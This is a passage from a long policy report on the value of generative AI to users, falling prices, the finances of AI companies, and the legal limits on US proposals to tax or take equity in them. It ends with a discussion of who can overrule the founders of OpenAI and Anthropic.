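In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues tried to measure users' gains directly. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users of tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether they would give up all such tools for a month for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to go without the tools for a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. This is the gain after subscription fees, because anyone who gave up the tools would also stop paying for them.

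The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the estimate at $183 billion by July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. That is about $540 per person in the United States, half of what Sanders promises from his fund. The value per user has fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from new users.

A small group of enthusiasts accounts for much of the total. Half of users said they would give up their tools for a month for about $11, or $138 a year. That is still 15 times the $9 a year that a 5% public stake in OpenAI might pay, although people could receive the $9 and keep using ChatGPT. The choice was also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they actually have to give something up. But the total could also be too low, because 12% refused even $500 and the researchers counted no value above that amount.

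Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025, and conclude that consumers get most of the gains. The comparison leaves out sales to businesses, which are now much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Their business customers presumably gain too, but the survey was not designed to measure that. The survey is therefore good evidence that chatbot users get a lot for their money, but much weaker evidence about how the gains from AI as a whole are divided between companies and everyone else.

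### Why AI keeps getting cheaper

Falling prices are the best evidence the market's defenders have. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching the same score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a task that cost $1 would cost 10 to 20 cents a year later, and 1 to 4 cents the year after that.

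Better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. The rest of the price drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Competition directly caused the thinner margins, and it also helped pass the other savings on to customers, because a company without rivals could have kept much more of them.

List prices fell even further. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. This drop overstates users' savings, because newer models often use many more tokens to work through a problem.

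Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year over the same period. Competition quickly makes last year's AI cheap, but a business that needs the best model to keep up with its rivals may pay more every year.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do much to hold prices down. Hosting companies compete to offer them at little more than the cost of the hardware. In November 2025 open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made the fewest errors. If an open-weight model does a job for $1, a customer will pay $5 for a closed one only if the better result is worth at least $4 more.

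R Street says American companies are cutting prices partly so that cheap Chinese open models don't undercut them. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, the pressure seems real but still modest. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but total revenue rose by $5.4 billion, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

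This pressure depends on companies continuing to give away models that cost them a great deal to train. If they stopped, existing open models would still be available but would soon fall behind.

### What the companies earn

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion, before stock pay |
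| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before stock pay |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |
| xAI | All of 2025 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion |

OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, counting the $2.6 billion of stock pay reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). But its losses are growing more slowly than its sales. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before.

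Anthropic is much closer to a steady profit. Its third-quarter loss included $2 billion in noncash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. R Street's claim that the leading AI companies have no profits to share is therefore right about OpenAI but out of date for Anthropic.

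xAI's current results are harder to separate. SpaceX now reports them together with the social network X and the computing capacity that it leases to others, including Anthropic and Google. This AI segment brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. SpaceX as a whole had an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which its internet service, Starlink, and related businesses earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together.

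Low profits are expected in a competitive market, but OpenAI can't sustain losses this large forever. Its investors are paying for part of what its users enjoy and will eventually want their money back. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, after Altman had called that a "last resort," as Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Some of the users' gains in the Stanford surveys may shrink as companies raise prices, add more ads or limit free use.

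Suppliers also take a share of the gains. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on having to buy computing capacity at short notice and at high prices.

### Whether competition will last

For now, people can switch between AI tools easily. Of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March, 81% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini, 19% Claude and 16% Grok. On average, they used 2.6 tools. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a large lead in users, but Anthropic earned more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter.

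Competing with the largest AI companies is much harder. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Somin says new firms enter regularly and names Perplexity as a competitor, but Perplexity built much of its search service on models that larger companies trained. A new company can start selling an AI product with little money, but it may have to buy the model from a competitor.

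That could let the model's owner give outside customers slower or less reliable access than its own products get, which economists call vertical foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a formal model of this and illustrates the possible harm with a loss of $25 billion to $65 billion a year from Google's products. These figures only give a sense of scale, since nobody has measured what worse service would cost the people who depend on it.

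The leading companies also have financial ties to their rivals. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Musk's company, which sells Grok, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic. Falling prices suggest that the companies still compete despite these ties, but Google might compete less fiercely with Anthropic because it profits when Anthropic succeeds.

Uncertainty about competition strengthens the case for an excess-profit tax, which would collect little if Somin is right and a lot if a few companies come to dominate. An equity transfer, by contrast, would give the government half of each company even if that company never earned an unusual profit.

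### Gains for users and losses for workers

The people who gain from cheap AI may not be the people whose jobs it replaces. A worker with a $60,000 salary who loses six months of pay loses $30,000, more than 200 times what the median user in the Stanford survey gains in a year. That worker can use the same cheap chatbot as everyone else, but it makes up for little of the loss.

Large losses of this kind do not yet show up across the whole labor market. However, Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026 the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak, and technology companies had announced more than 142,000 layoffs that year. AI may not have caused all of these. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, complained that some companies blame AI for layoffs because investors like to hear it.

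Payroll records allow a better comparison. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for problems at particular employers. Pay had changed much less than employment. If that pattern continues, wage statistics will miss much of the harm, because they leave out people companies never hired.

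Defenders of the market can reasonably reply that cheaper services leave customers with more to spend elsewhere, which creates other jobs, and that governments can use ordinary taxes to help displaced workers. But a government that uses taxes this way is no longer relying on competition alone to spread the gains.

### Whether a levy would reduce investment

R Street cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that AI-related investment added more to American growth in 2025 than information technology did during the dot-com boom. A levy that stopped much of this investment would be costly. The companies also depend on outside money. In the third quarter, SpaceX had $14.6 billion in revenue and spent $19.6 billion on equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets.

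How much investment would fall depends on the levy. Sanders's bill would give investors good reason to stay away, since it would also dilute their holdings whenever a company issued new shares. A 5% stake would discourage them far less. A one-time tax on past gains, like Britain's tax on privatized utilities, should do little harm if investors don't expect another. R Street's warning about China is plausible for the 50% transfer, but R Street doesn't estimate how far American companies would fall behind.

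### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, including their ownership in companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). An Anthropic co-founder who lived in California and held $20 billion in shares would have owed about $1 billion. The health-care workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care.

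Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. Opponents spent $378 million, less than half a cent for each dollar the tax was supposed to raise. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was among the large donors. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax.

Voters narrowly approved a rival measure, Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028. Californians still supported other taxes on the rich. In the same election they extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million.

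Opponents had warned that billionaires would leave California and the state would lose their income tax. The tax would have applied to people who lived there on January 1, 2026, and some made preparations before then. In the preceding weeks, according to press reports at the time, Larry Page moved several of his business entities out of the state and Peter Thiel's investment firm announced an office in Miami. But re-registering a holding company is a much smaller step than moving Google. Musk had moved to Texas in 2020, years before the tax was proposed, and SpaceX's headquarters followed later. Because the tax never took effect, nobody can say how many founders it would have driven away.

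Research on earlier taxes suggests that most rich people stay, but the very richest are more willing to move. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Young, Varner and colleagues studied the tax records of Americans who earned at least $1 million a year. About 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. In *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), Moretti and Wilson studied the 400 richest Americans after a 2001 change in federal law made state estate taxes much more expensive for them. The number living in states with such a tax fell by 35% relative to other states. Still, most states would collect more from an estate tax than they would lose in income tax from the people who left.

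Companies also respond to taxes. Giroud and Rauh (2019), in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, found that companies operating in several states cut jobs where corporate taxes rose. About half of the effect came from companies moving activity to other states, so the country as a whole lost fewer jobs than the states that raised taxes.

All of these studies concern moves within the United States, which are much easier than escaping a federal tax. A founder who moves from San Francisco to Miami still owes federal tax, and so does an American citizen who moves to Dubai. Wealthy people who give up their citizenship may owe tax on their unsold shares when they do. An AI company would also have to find enough computing capacity abroad and persuade its researchers to move there. Investors can respond much more easily, by putting new money into something else, so a badly designed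 federal levy would probably hurt the industry more by reducing investment than by driving founders away.

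## Whether US law allows a compulsory transfer of shares

The US Constitution lets Congress tax people and companies without giving them anything in return. It also lets the government take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment then requires "just compensation," which normally means the property's market value at the time of the taking. Sanders's bill calls its transfer of shares a tax. If the courts agreed, the public fund would get the shares without paying for them. If they ruled it a taking, the government would owe the shares' market value, which Sanders himself estimates at $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year.

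The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill in court. They could argue that the transfer is a taking, or that even if it is a tax, the Constitution makes it almost impossible to collect.

### The oyster-shell case

The best precedent for a tax paid in something other than money is *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), a Supreme Court case about oyster shells in Maryland. In the 1920s the state's oyster beds were running out, and experts reported that the only practical way to save them was to put empty shells back for young oysters to grow on. A 1927 law therefore required oyster packers to pay $25 for a license and hand over at least 10% of their empty shells. One firm offered the $25 but not the shells, which it said the state was taking without compensation. The Court ruled for Maryland, reasoning that the state could have charged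 each packer 10% of the shells' value in money, so it could require the shells instead.

The justices called the shells "ordinary articles of commerce," which a packer wanted only because they could be turned into money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think corporate shares fit the same description.

Maryland's law allowed payment in cash, but the choice belonged to the state. By May 1 each year, officials told the packers whether they wanted shells or money. This helps Sanders, whose bill accepts only newly issued shares. But the cash alternative also put a dollar value on each packer's tax, and the ruling depends on the state's power to collect that amount. The packers conceded that Maryland had this power, but AI companies would not concede that Congress can collect half of their value in cash, because such a tax might break the constitutional rule on direct taxes.

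The justices also noted that the shells were worth little and that Maryland would use them to help the packers' own industry. It would be hard to argue that half of Anthropic is worth little, or that the government would use it to help the AI industry.

### The raisin case

Somin argues in his post on The Volokh Conspiracy that Sanders's plan is plainly a taking. He relies on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that New York had to compensate a landlord for forcing her to accept cable television equipment on her roof. He reasons that if taking a small part of a roof counts, so does taking half of a company. He adds that calling the transfer a tax doesn't change this, since otherwise the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

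*Loretto* shows that a taking can be small, but it concerned land, and nobody defended the cable box as a tax. A later case about raisins is closer to a compulsory transfer of shares. To keep the market orderly, a federal program required raisin growers to give the government part of their crop in some years, including 47% in the 2002–03 season. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over any and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and about $200,000 more for disobeying the order.

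In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the program was a taking, even though the growers were entitled to any net proceeds from the government's sales. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home." The rule may not be limited to physical objects. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Roberts quoted an older decision that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying for it.

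According to JD Supra, Roberts wrote that the oyster case did not apply because Maryland's oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the raisins were private property. Sanders's bill declares AI "a public resource," which might make AI companies' position more like that of the oyster packers. But in a 1980 case about interest on money deposited with a court, the justices held that a state cannot turn private property into public property just by declaring it public.

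Roberts's distinction is not entirely convincing. A small percentage of the oysters came from Virginia and New Jersey, and the 1929 ruling let Maryland demand those shells too. The justices in that case relied on the state's power to tax, not on its ownership of the oysters. In *Horne*, the government defended the raisin program as market regulation rather than as a tax. *Horne* therefore leaves room for a genuine tax that people pay in property, but it makes the oyster case a weak basis for a transfer worth trillions of dollars.

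### What separates a tax from a taking

Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the law professor Ari Glogower's account of how courts distinguish a tax from a taking. A tax usually falls on a broad group and pays for general public purposes, while a taking usually falls on a particular owner or piece of property, often for a particular use. Sanders's bill looks like a tax in both respects, because it covers every company with enough AI sales and Congress could spend the proceeds on many public purposes. But it demands one specific kind of property, new shares in the company itself, which looks more like a taking.

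Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider this the most substantial hurdle for their plan. Some courts and scholars distinguish specific assets from fungible property, such as dollars, in which any unit is as good as another. Anthropic's publicly traded shares may be close enough to fungible, though no court has decided. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. Anthropic's Class T share is not fungible, because there is only one.

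*Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023) creates another difficulty for Sanders's bill. A Minnesota county sold a woman's condominium for $40,000 to collect a tax debt of about $15,000, and kept the difference. The Supreme Court held that a government may seize property to collect a tax but may not keep more than the taxpayer owes. The bill does not set the tax in dollars, so a court could not check whether the shares were worth more than the debt.

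Congress could fix both problems by setting the tax in dollars and accepting cash or shares at market price. But any company that could raise the cash would then pay it and keep the government off its board, and Sanders cares more about the board seats than the money.

### Whether dilution takes anything

Supporters can also argue that the bill takes nothing from existing shareholders. As Bearer-Friend and Polcz put it, issuing new shares does not confiscate the old ones but "simply dilutes their value."

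Suppose an investor owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares and the company is worth $1 million, so the investor's stake is worth $100,000. If the company gives every owner one new share for each old one, the investor has 200 of 2,000 shares, still worth $100,000. If the 1,000 new shares go to the government instead, the investor keeps the original 100 shares, but they are now 100 of 2,000 and worth $50,000, and the other $50,000 has gone to the government.

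*Horne* gives some support to both sides. Roberts accepted that the government could limit raisin sales without compensating growers, even if they lost as much money as they would if it took their raisins. Because he considered how the government acted as well as the economic effect, supporters of the bill can argue that dilution leaves every old share with its owner. But he also distinguished regulating property from acquiring it. The fund would acquire half of the existing owners' claim on a company's profits, so a court would probably see an acquisition.

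The transfer of votes makes this more likely. Somin notes that control is one of the key elements of property, and that Sanders openly wants it. In *Loretto* the justices worried that a contrary ruling would let the government requisition apartments as permanent government offices. Filling half of a company's board seats is a similar intrusion. Under the bill Sanders introduced in the Senate, the government's directors could also act against the other owners' financial interests, which is odd for a tax meant to raise revenue.

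Congress often uses taxes to change behavior, as it does with tobacco, and courts allow it. The shares' voting rights therefore hurt the bill's chances in court but would not decide the case on their own. A fund that held only non-voting shares would be easier to defend, because it would work much like a tax on profits.

Diluted shareholders might also struggle to establish their right to sue. In 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG with a loan and took almost 80% of its equity as a condition. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. A trial judge agreed in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the equity but awarded no money, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later, an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. Anthropic's board would presumably sue over a 50% transfer, but the fund could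 then use its shares to elect directors who would vote to drop the case.

### The rule on direct taxes

Even if the transfer is a tax, the constitutional rules for it depend on whether it is direct or indirect, as the Supreme Court explained in *Moore v. United States* (2024). An indirect tax falls on an activity or a transaction, such as selling gasoline, and need only follow the same rule nationwide. A direct tax falls on people or property, and Congress must apportion it so that each state's share of the revenue matches its share of the population. Income taxes count as indirect, and the Sixteenth Amendment confirms that Congress need not apportion them.

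If the courts call Sanders's levy a direct tax, it would have to be apportioned among the states by population, which would make it unworkable. To raise $7 trillion, Congress would have to collect about $20,600 for every resident of every state. Vermont, which Sanders represents, would have to supply about $13 billion even though it has no frontier AI company. Congress appears not to have enacted an apportioned tax since the Civil War.

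The bill describes the levy as an excise, a type of indirect tax, on "systemically important AI activity." Congress took a similar approach in 1916, when it imposed an excise on doing business as a corporation and set it at 50 cents for every $1,000 of the fair value of the company's stock. The Supreme Court treated this tax as an excise in a 1925 case. A tax can therefore fall on an activity even when the amount depends on what a company is worth.

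But 50 cents per $1,000 is 0.05%, a thousandth of the rate Sanders proposes. The amount owed under his bill also depends little on how much AI activity a company carries out. Anthropic would owe half of its equity whether it sold $300 million of AI services a year or $60 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say their version could count as an excise but concede that "in economic effect it is likely to be viewed as a property tax."

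### What *Moore* left undecided

Charles and Kathleen Moore invested $40,000 in a company in India, which made large profits but paid them no dividend. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in such companies, and the Moores owed $14,729. They argued that this was a direct tax on their shares. Seven justices disagreed. The Court reasoned that the company had earned income and that Congress may tax either a company or its owners on that income.

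Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, added that it did not address taxes on holdings, wealth or net worth, or on the rising value of property. The Court also did not decide whether income must be "realized," meaning that someone has received it, for example by selling shares. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Samuel Alito, wrote separately that it must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income*. Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch took the same view in dissent, making four justices, one short of a majority.

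The Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead* argues that Kavanaugh's opinion is full of legal rules that would undermine a wealth tax. The Federalist Society's *Moore v. United States and the Uncertainty About "Direct" and "Indirect" Taxes* (2024) reports that some commentators still think such a tax could be indirect. A ruling that income must be realized would mainly threaten yearly taxes on founders' unsold shares. Sanders's levy does not tax income, so its fate depends more on how broadly the courts let Congress define "excise."

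*Moore* suggests that Congress could more safely tax founders on their share of a company's profits, even if the company paid no dividend. Congress would probably have to stop taxing the company on the same profits, because the Court declined to approve taxing both. The tax would raise nothing from a founder whose company was losing money.

Supporters of an equity tax have to answer both objections. To rely on the oyster case, they need a lawful cash tax of the same size, and that tax must fall on an activity to avoid apportionment. The closest equivalent to Maryland's law would be a tax on AI revenue, paid in shares at the market price. A 10% tax would take about $6.8 billion a year from Anthropic based on its third-quarter sales pace, or less than 0.5% of its shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation. If its sales and valuation stayed the same, the public would own half of Anthropic after about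 150 years.

### What the president can do without Congress

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who ordered AI companies to hand over shares would very likely lose for the same reason, even if he offered to pay.

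Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, points out that the Trump administration has avoided this problem by getting companies to consent. The administration still needs a law that lets an agency acquire shares, and Harrell identifies four that it has used or could use.

| Law | What it allows | Example | Usefulness for a stake in an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
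| CHIPS Act | Financial help for making chips in the United States, on terms the Commerce Department chooses | Intel | Low, unless the company makes chips |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Purchases and support that expand critical production | MP Materials | Possible, if Congress has provided the money |
| Defense Production Act, section 721 | Conditions on foreign takeovers that threaten national security | US Steel | Only when a foreign investor is involved |
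| BUILD Act of 2018 | Minority investments by the government's international development bank | Equity in development projects | Clear permission to buy shares, but for projects that promote development abroad |

Only the BUILD Act expressly mentions buying equity. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring companies that received CHIPS Act money to give the government shares or warrants, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment. The CHIPS Act neither permits nor forbids such stakes, and Harrell thinks the Intel deal probably complies with its wording while violating its spirit.

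A challenger could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance. That argument would be stronger against a 5% stake in OpenAI than against the government's Intel stake, because the OpenAI shares would be worth about seven times what the government paid for its Intel shares. A 1945 law also bars agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" without specific authority from Congress. Taking a small minority stake probably wouldn't violate that law, but taking a controlling stake might.

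It is less clear who would bring such a case. A company that has agreed to a stake is unlikely to sue, and it can be hard for a shareholder to sue instead, as the AIG case shows. Harrell thinks that a competitor, or a company that lost a grant or license because it refused to give up shares, might try. For now, a negotiated stake is fairly safe from the courts even if its legal basis is weak. Politics may be a bigger threat, because a later administration could give up the stake by contract, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn.

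### Export licenses and other permits

The government can pressure a company by withholding something it needs. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licenses. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbor charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value as it applied to exports, because the amount did not match the harbor services that exporters used. A 15% cut of revenue does not match the cost of processing a license either, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export-license applications.

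The administration can answer that the chipmakers agreed to pay. The chipmakers have little reason to sue, since the deal lets them keep 85% of the revenue instead of getting none. In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States, including chips on their way to China. An import tax is easier to defend, though a chipmaker could argue that this one is really an export tax. The same objection would apply if the government demanded shares instead of revenue in return for an export license.

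A government that demanded shares in return for a data center's building permit would face a different limit. In cases about land, the Supreme Court has ruled that a government may demand property in return for a building permit only if the demand is related to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), it extended this rule to demands for money and to applicants who refuse a demand and are denied a permit. An agency could probably require a data center's owner to pay for a new power line, but a demand for 5% of the owner's shares would be unrelated to the harm the data center would cause. The Court has not settled whether the rule also covers permits that have nothing to do with land.

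Permission to release an AI model is closer to permission to sell a product. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require pesticide makers to submit safety data, including trade secrets, before selling their products. Roberts refused to extend this to the Hornes, writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack."

A model that can help someone break into computer networks is more like a pesticide than a raisin, so the government could probably require a company to provide safety data before releasing it. A seat on the board might give the government some of the same information, but a claim on half of the profits would not make the model safer.

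### How risky each instrument is

The table runs roughly from the safest instrument to the riskiest.

| Instrument | Legal risk | What would settle the main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher tax on ordinary or excess profits | Very low | Nothing more, since Congress has taxed corporate profits since 1909 |
| Cash excise on AI revenue | Low | A ruling that the tax falls on selling AI, not on owning property |
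| Stake that a company gives willingly | Low in practice | A ruling on whether rivals or diluted shareholders can sue, and then on whether the agency had authority |
| Excise on AI revenue, paid in shares at market price | Moderate | A ruling on whether the oyster case still applies after *Horne*, and whether it covers shares |
| Yearly tax on founders' unsold shares | High | A ruling on the questions *Moore* avoided: whether income must be realized, and whether a wealth tax is direct |
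| One-time transfer of half the equity, without votes | High | Rulings on whether dilution is a taking and whether an excise can take half of a company's value |
| Sanders's transfer, with votes | Very high | The same rulings, plus one on whether Congress can acquire control of a company through a tax |
| Shares demanded in return for a permit | Very high if the company refuses and sues | A ruling on whether the limits on land permits apply to other permits |
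| Seizure by presidential order | Almost certain to fail | *Youngstown* already covers it |

If Congress passed Sanders's bill, the companies might have to hand over the shares before a court ruled on it. With narrow exceptions, federal law bars lawsuits to stop the government from collecting a tax, so taxpayers must pay first and then sue for a refund. In its 2012 decision on President Barack Obama's health care law, the Supreme Court held that whether Congress calls a charge a "tax" or a "penalty" matters for this rule but does not settle whether the charge is constitutional.

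Such cases can be slow. The Hornes first refused to hand over their raisins in 2002 and did not win until 2015. If an AI company's case took even half as long, the government could vote the company's shares for more than six years before a court ordered it to return them. By then the government's directors might have canceled products, replaced the chief executive or turned away investors, and returning the shares would not undo those decisions.

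## Whether anyone can overrule or remove the founders

Most of the ways a government could take control of an AI company would be hard to defend in court. For now, any check on the companies' leaders must come mainly from directors, trustees, shareholders and employees. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies whose board has dismissed its chief executive, and he returned within five days.

### Altman's dismissal and return

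In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI. Altman had one seat and no shares. On November 17 four of the other directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. No investor had the votes to overrule them.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. Besides loyalty, they had a financial motive, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If everyone left, the nonprofit would control a company with no staff. The board gave in, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost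 their seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they had no successor the staff would accept, and they explained very little in public. A better-prepared board might have succeeded. Still, a chief executive whose employees will follow him to a competitor can in effect block his own removal, even though no charter gives him that power.

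In a paper that Gioino describes, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry that people whom a company appoints to guard its mission can hurt both investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states then sold Unilever investments held by their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, because Altman stayed while the directors and many researchers who worried most about safety left.

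Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given such guardians power over investors, and the third is Anthropic. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a right to overrule a company's owners or managers is fragile if everyone else at the company opposes its use.

### What the state attorneys general can do

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. This gave two of them leverage over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the plan, in return for several commitments:

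- The OpenAI Foundation keeps the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

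Jennings and Bonta could go to court if OpenAI broke these commitments, which makes them the only public officials with an ongoing role in how a frontier AI company governs itself. But they can't choose a director or dismiss Altman, and without relying on OpenAI's experts, they would have trouble judging whether a model was safe enough to release.

The Foundation is also a weak check, because nearly all of its directors sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. Fried told Gioino that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023," and that Altman had selected the current board. The second point is slightly too strong, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat afterwards. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure gets in the way of selling shares to the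 public.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, has tried to buy control of it and has also sued. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but the board unanimously refused.

Musk's lawsuit, filed in 2024, accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for private gain. At the trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury ruled against Musk because he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. That question would come back to court only if an appeals court revived the case.

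OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years, and each step was easier to defend than the overall change. A donor who sues after the first step may struggle to show much harm, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's suit, so the verdict doesn't limit what they can do.

### Anthropic's trust

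Anthropic has seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the final terms of the November share sale let the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of them with its Class T share. The co-founders decide the other three with their Class F share.

A majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's four directors, out of seven, could dismiss Dario Amodei without asking any founder or investor. He could still stay on the board, because the founders' votes decide who fills his seat. One of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, which could matter a lot in a close vote because the other three trust directors couldn't dismiss him on their own.

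The trust has four trustees and one vacancy:

| Trustee | Background |
| --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defense and technology |

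Of the five trustees Anthropic first chose in 2023, only Shah remains. One of the others was Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. None of the current four comes from that field, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they aren't entirely separate from it. In August 2026 a fifth trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The trustees must also tell a committee of Anthropic's board in advance whom they plan to appoint. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally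 expects independent directors on such a committee but exempts companies that have a controller, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

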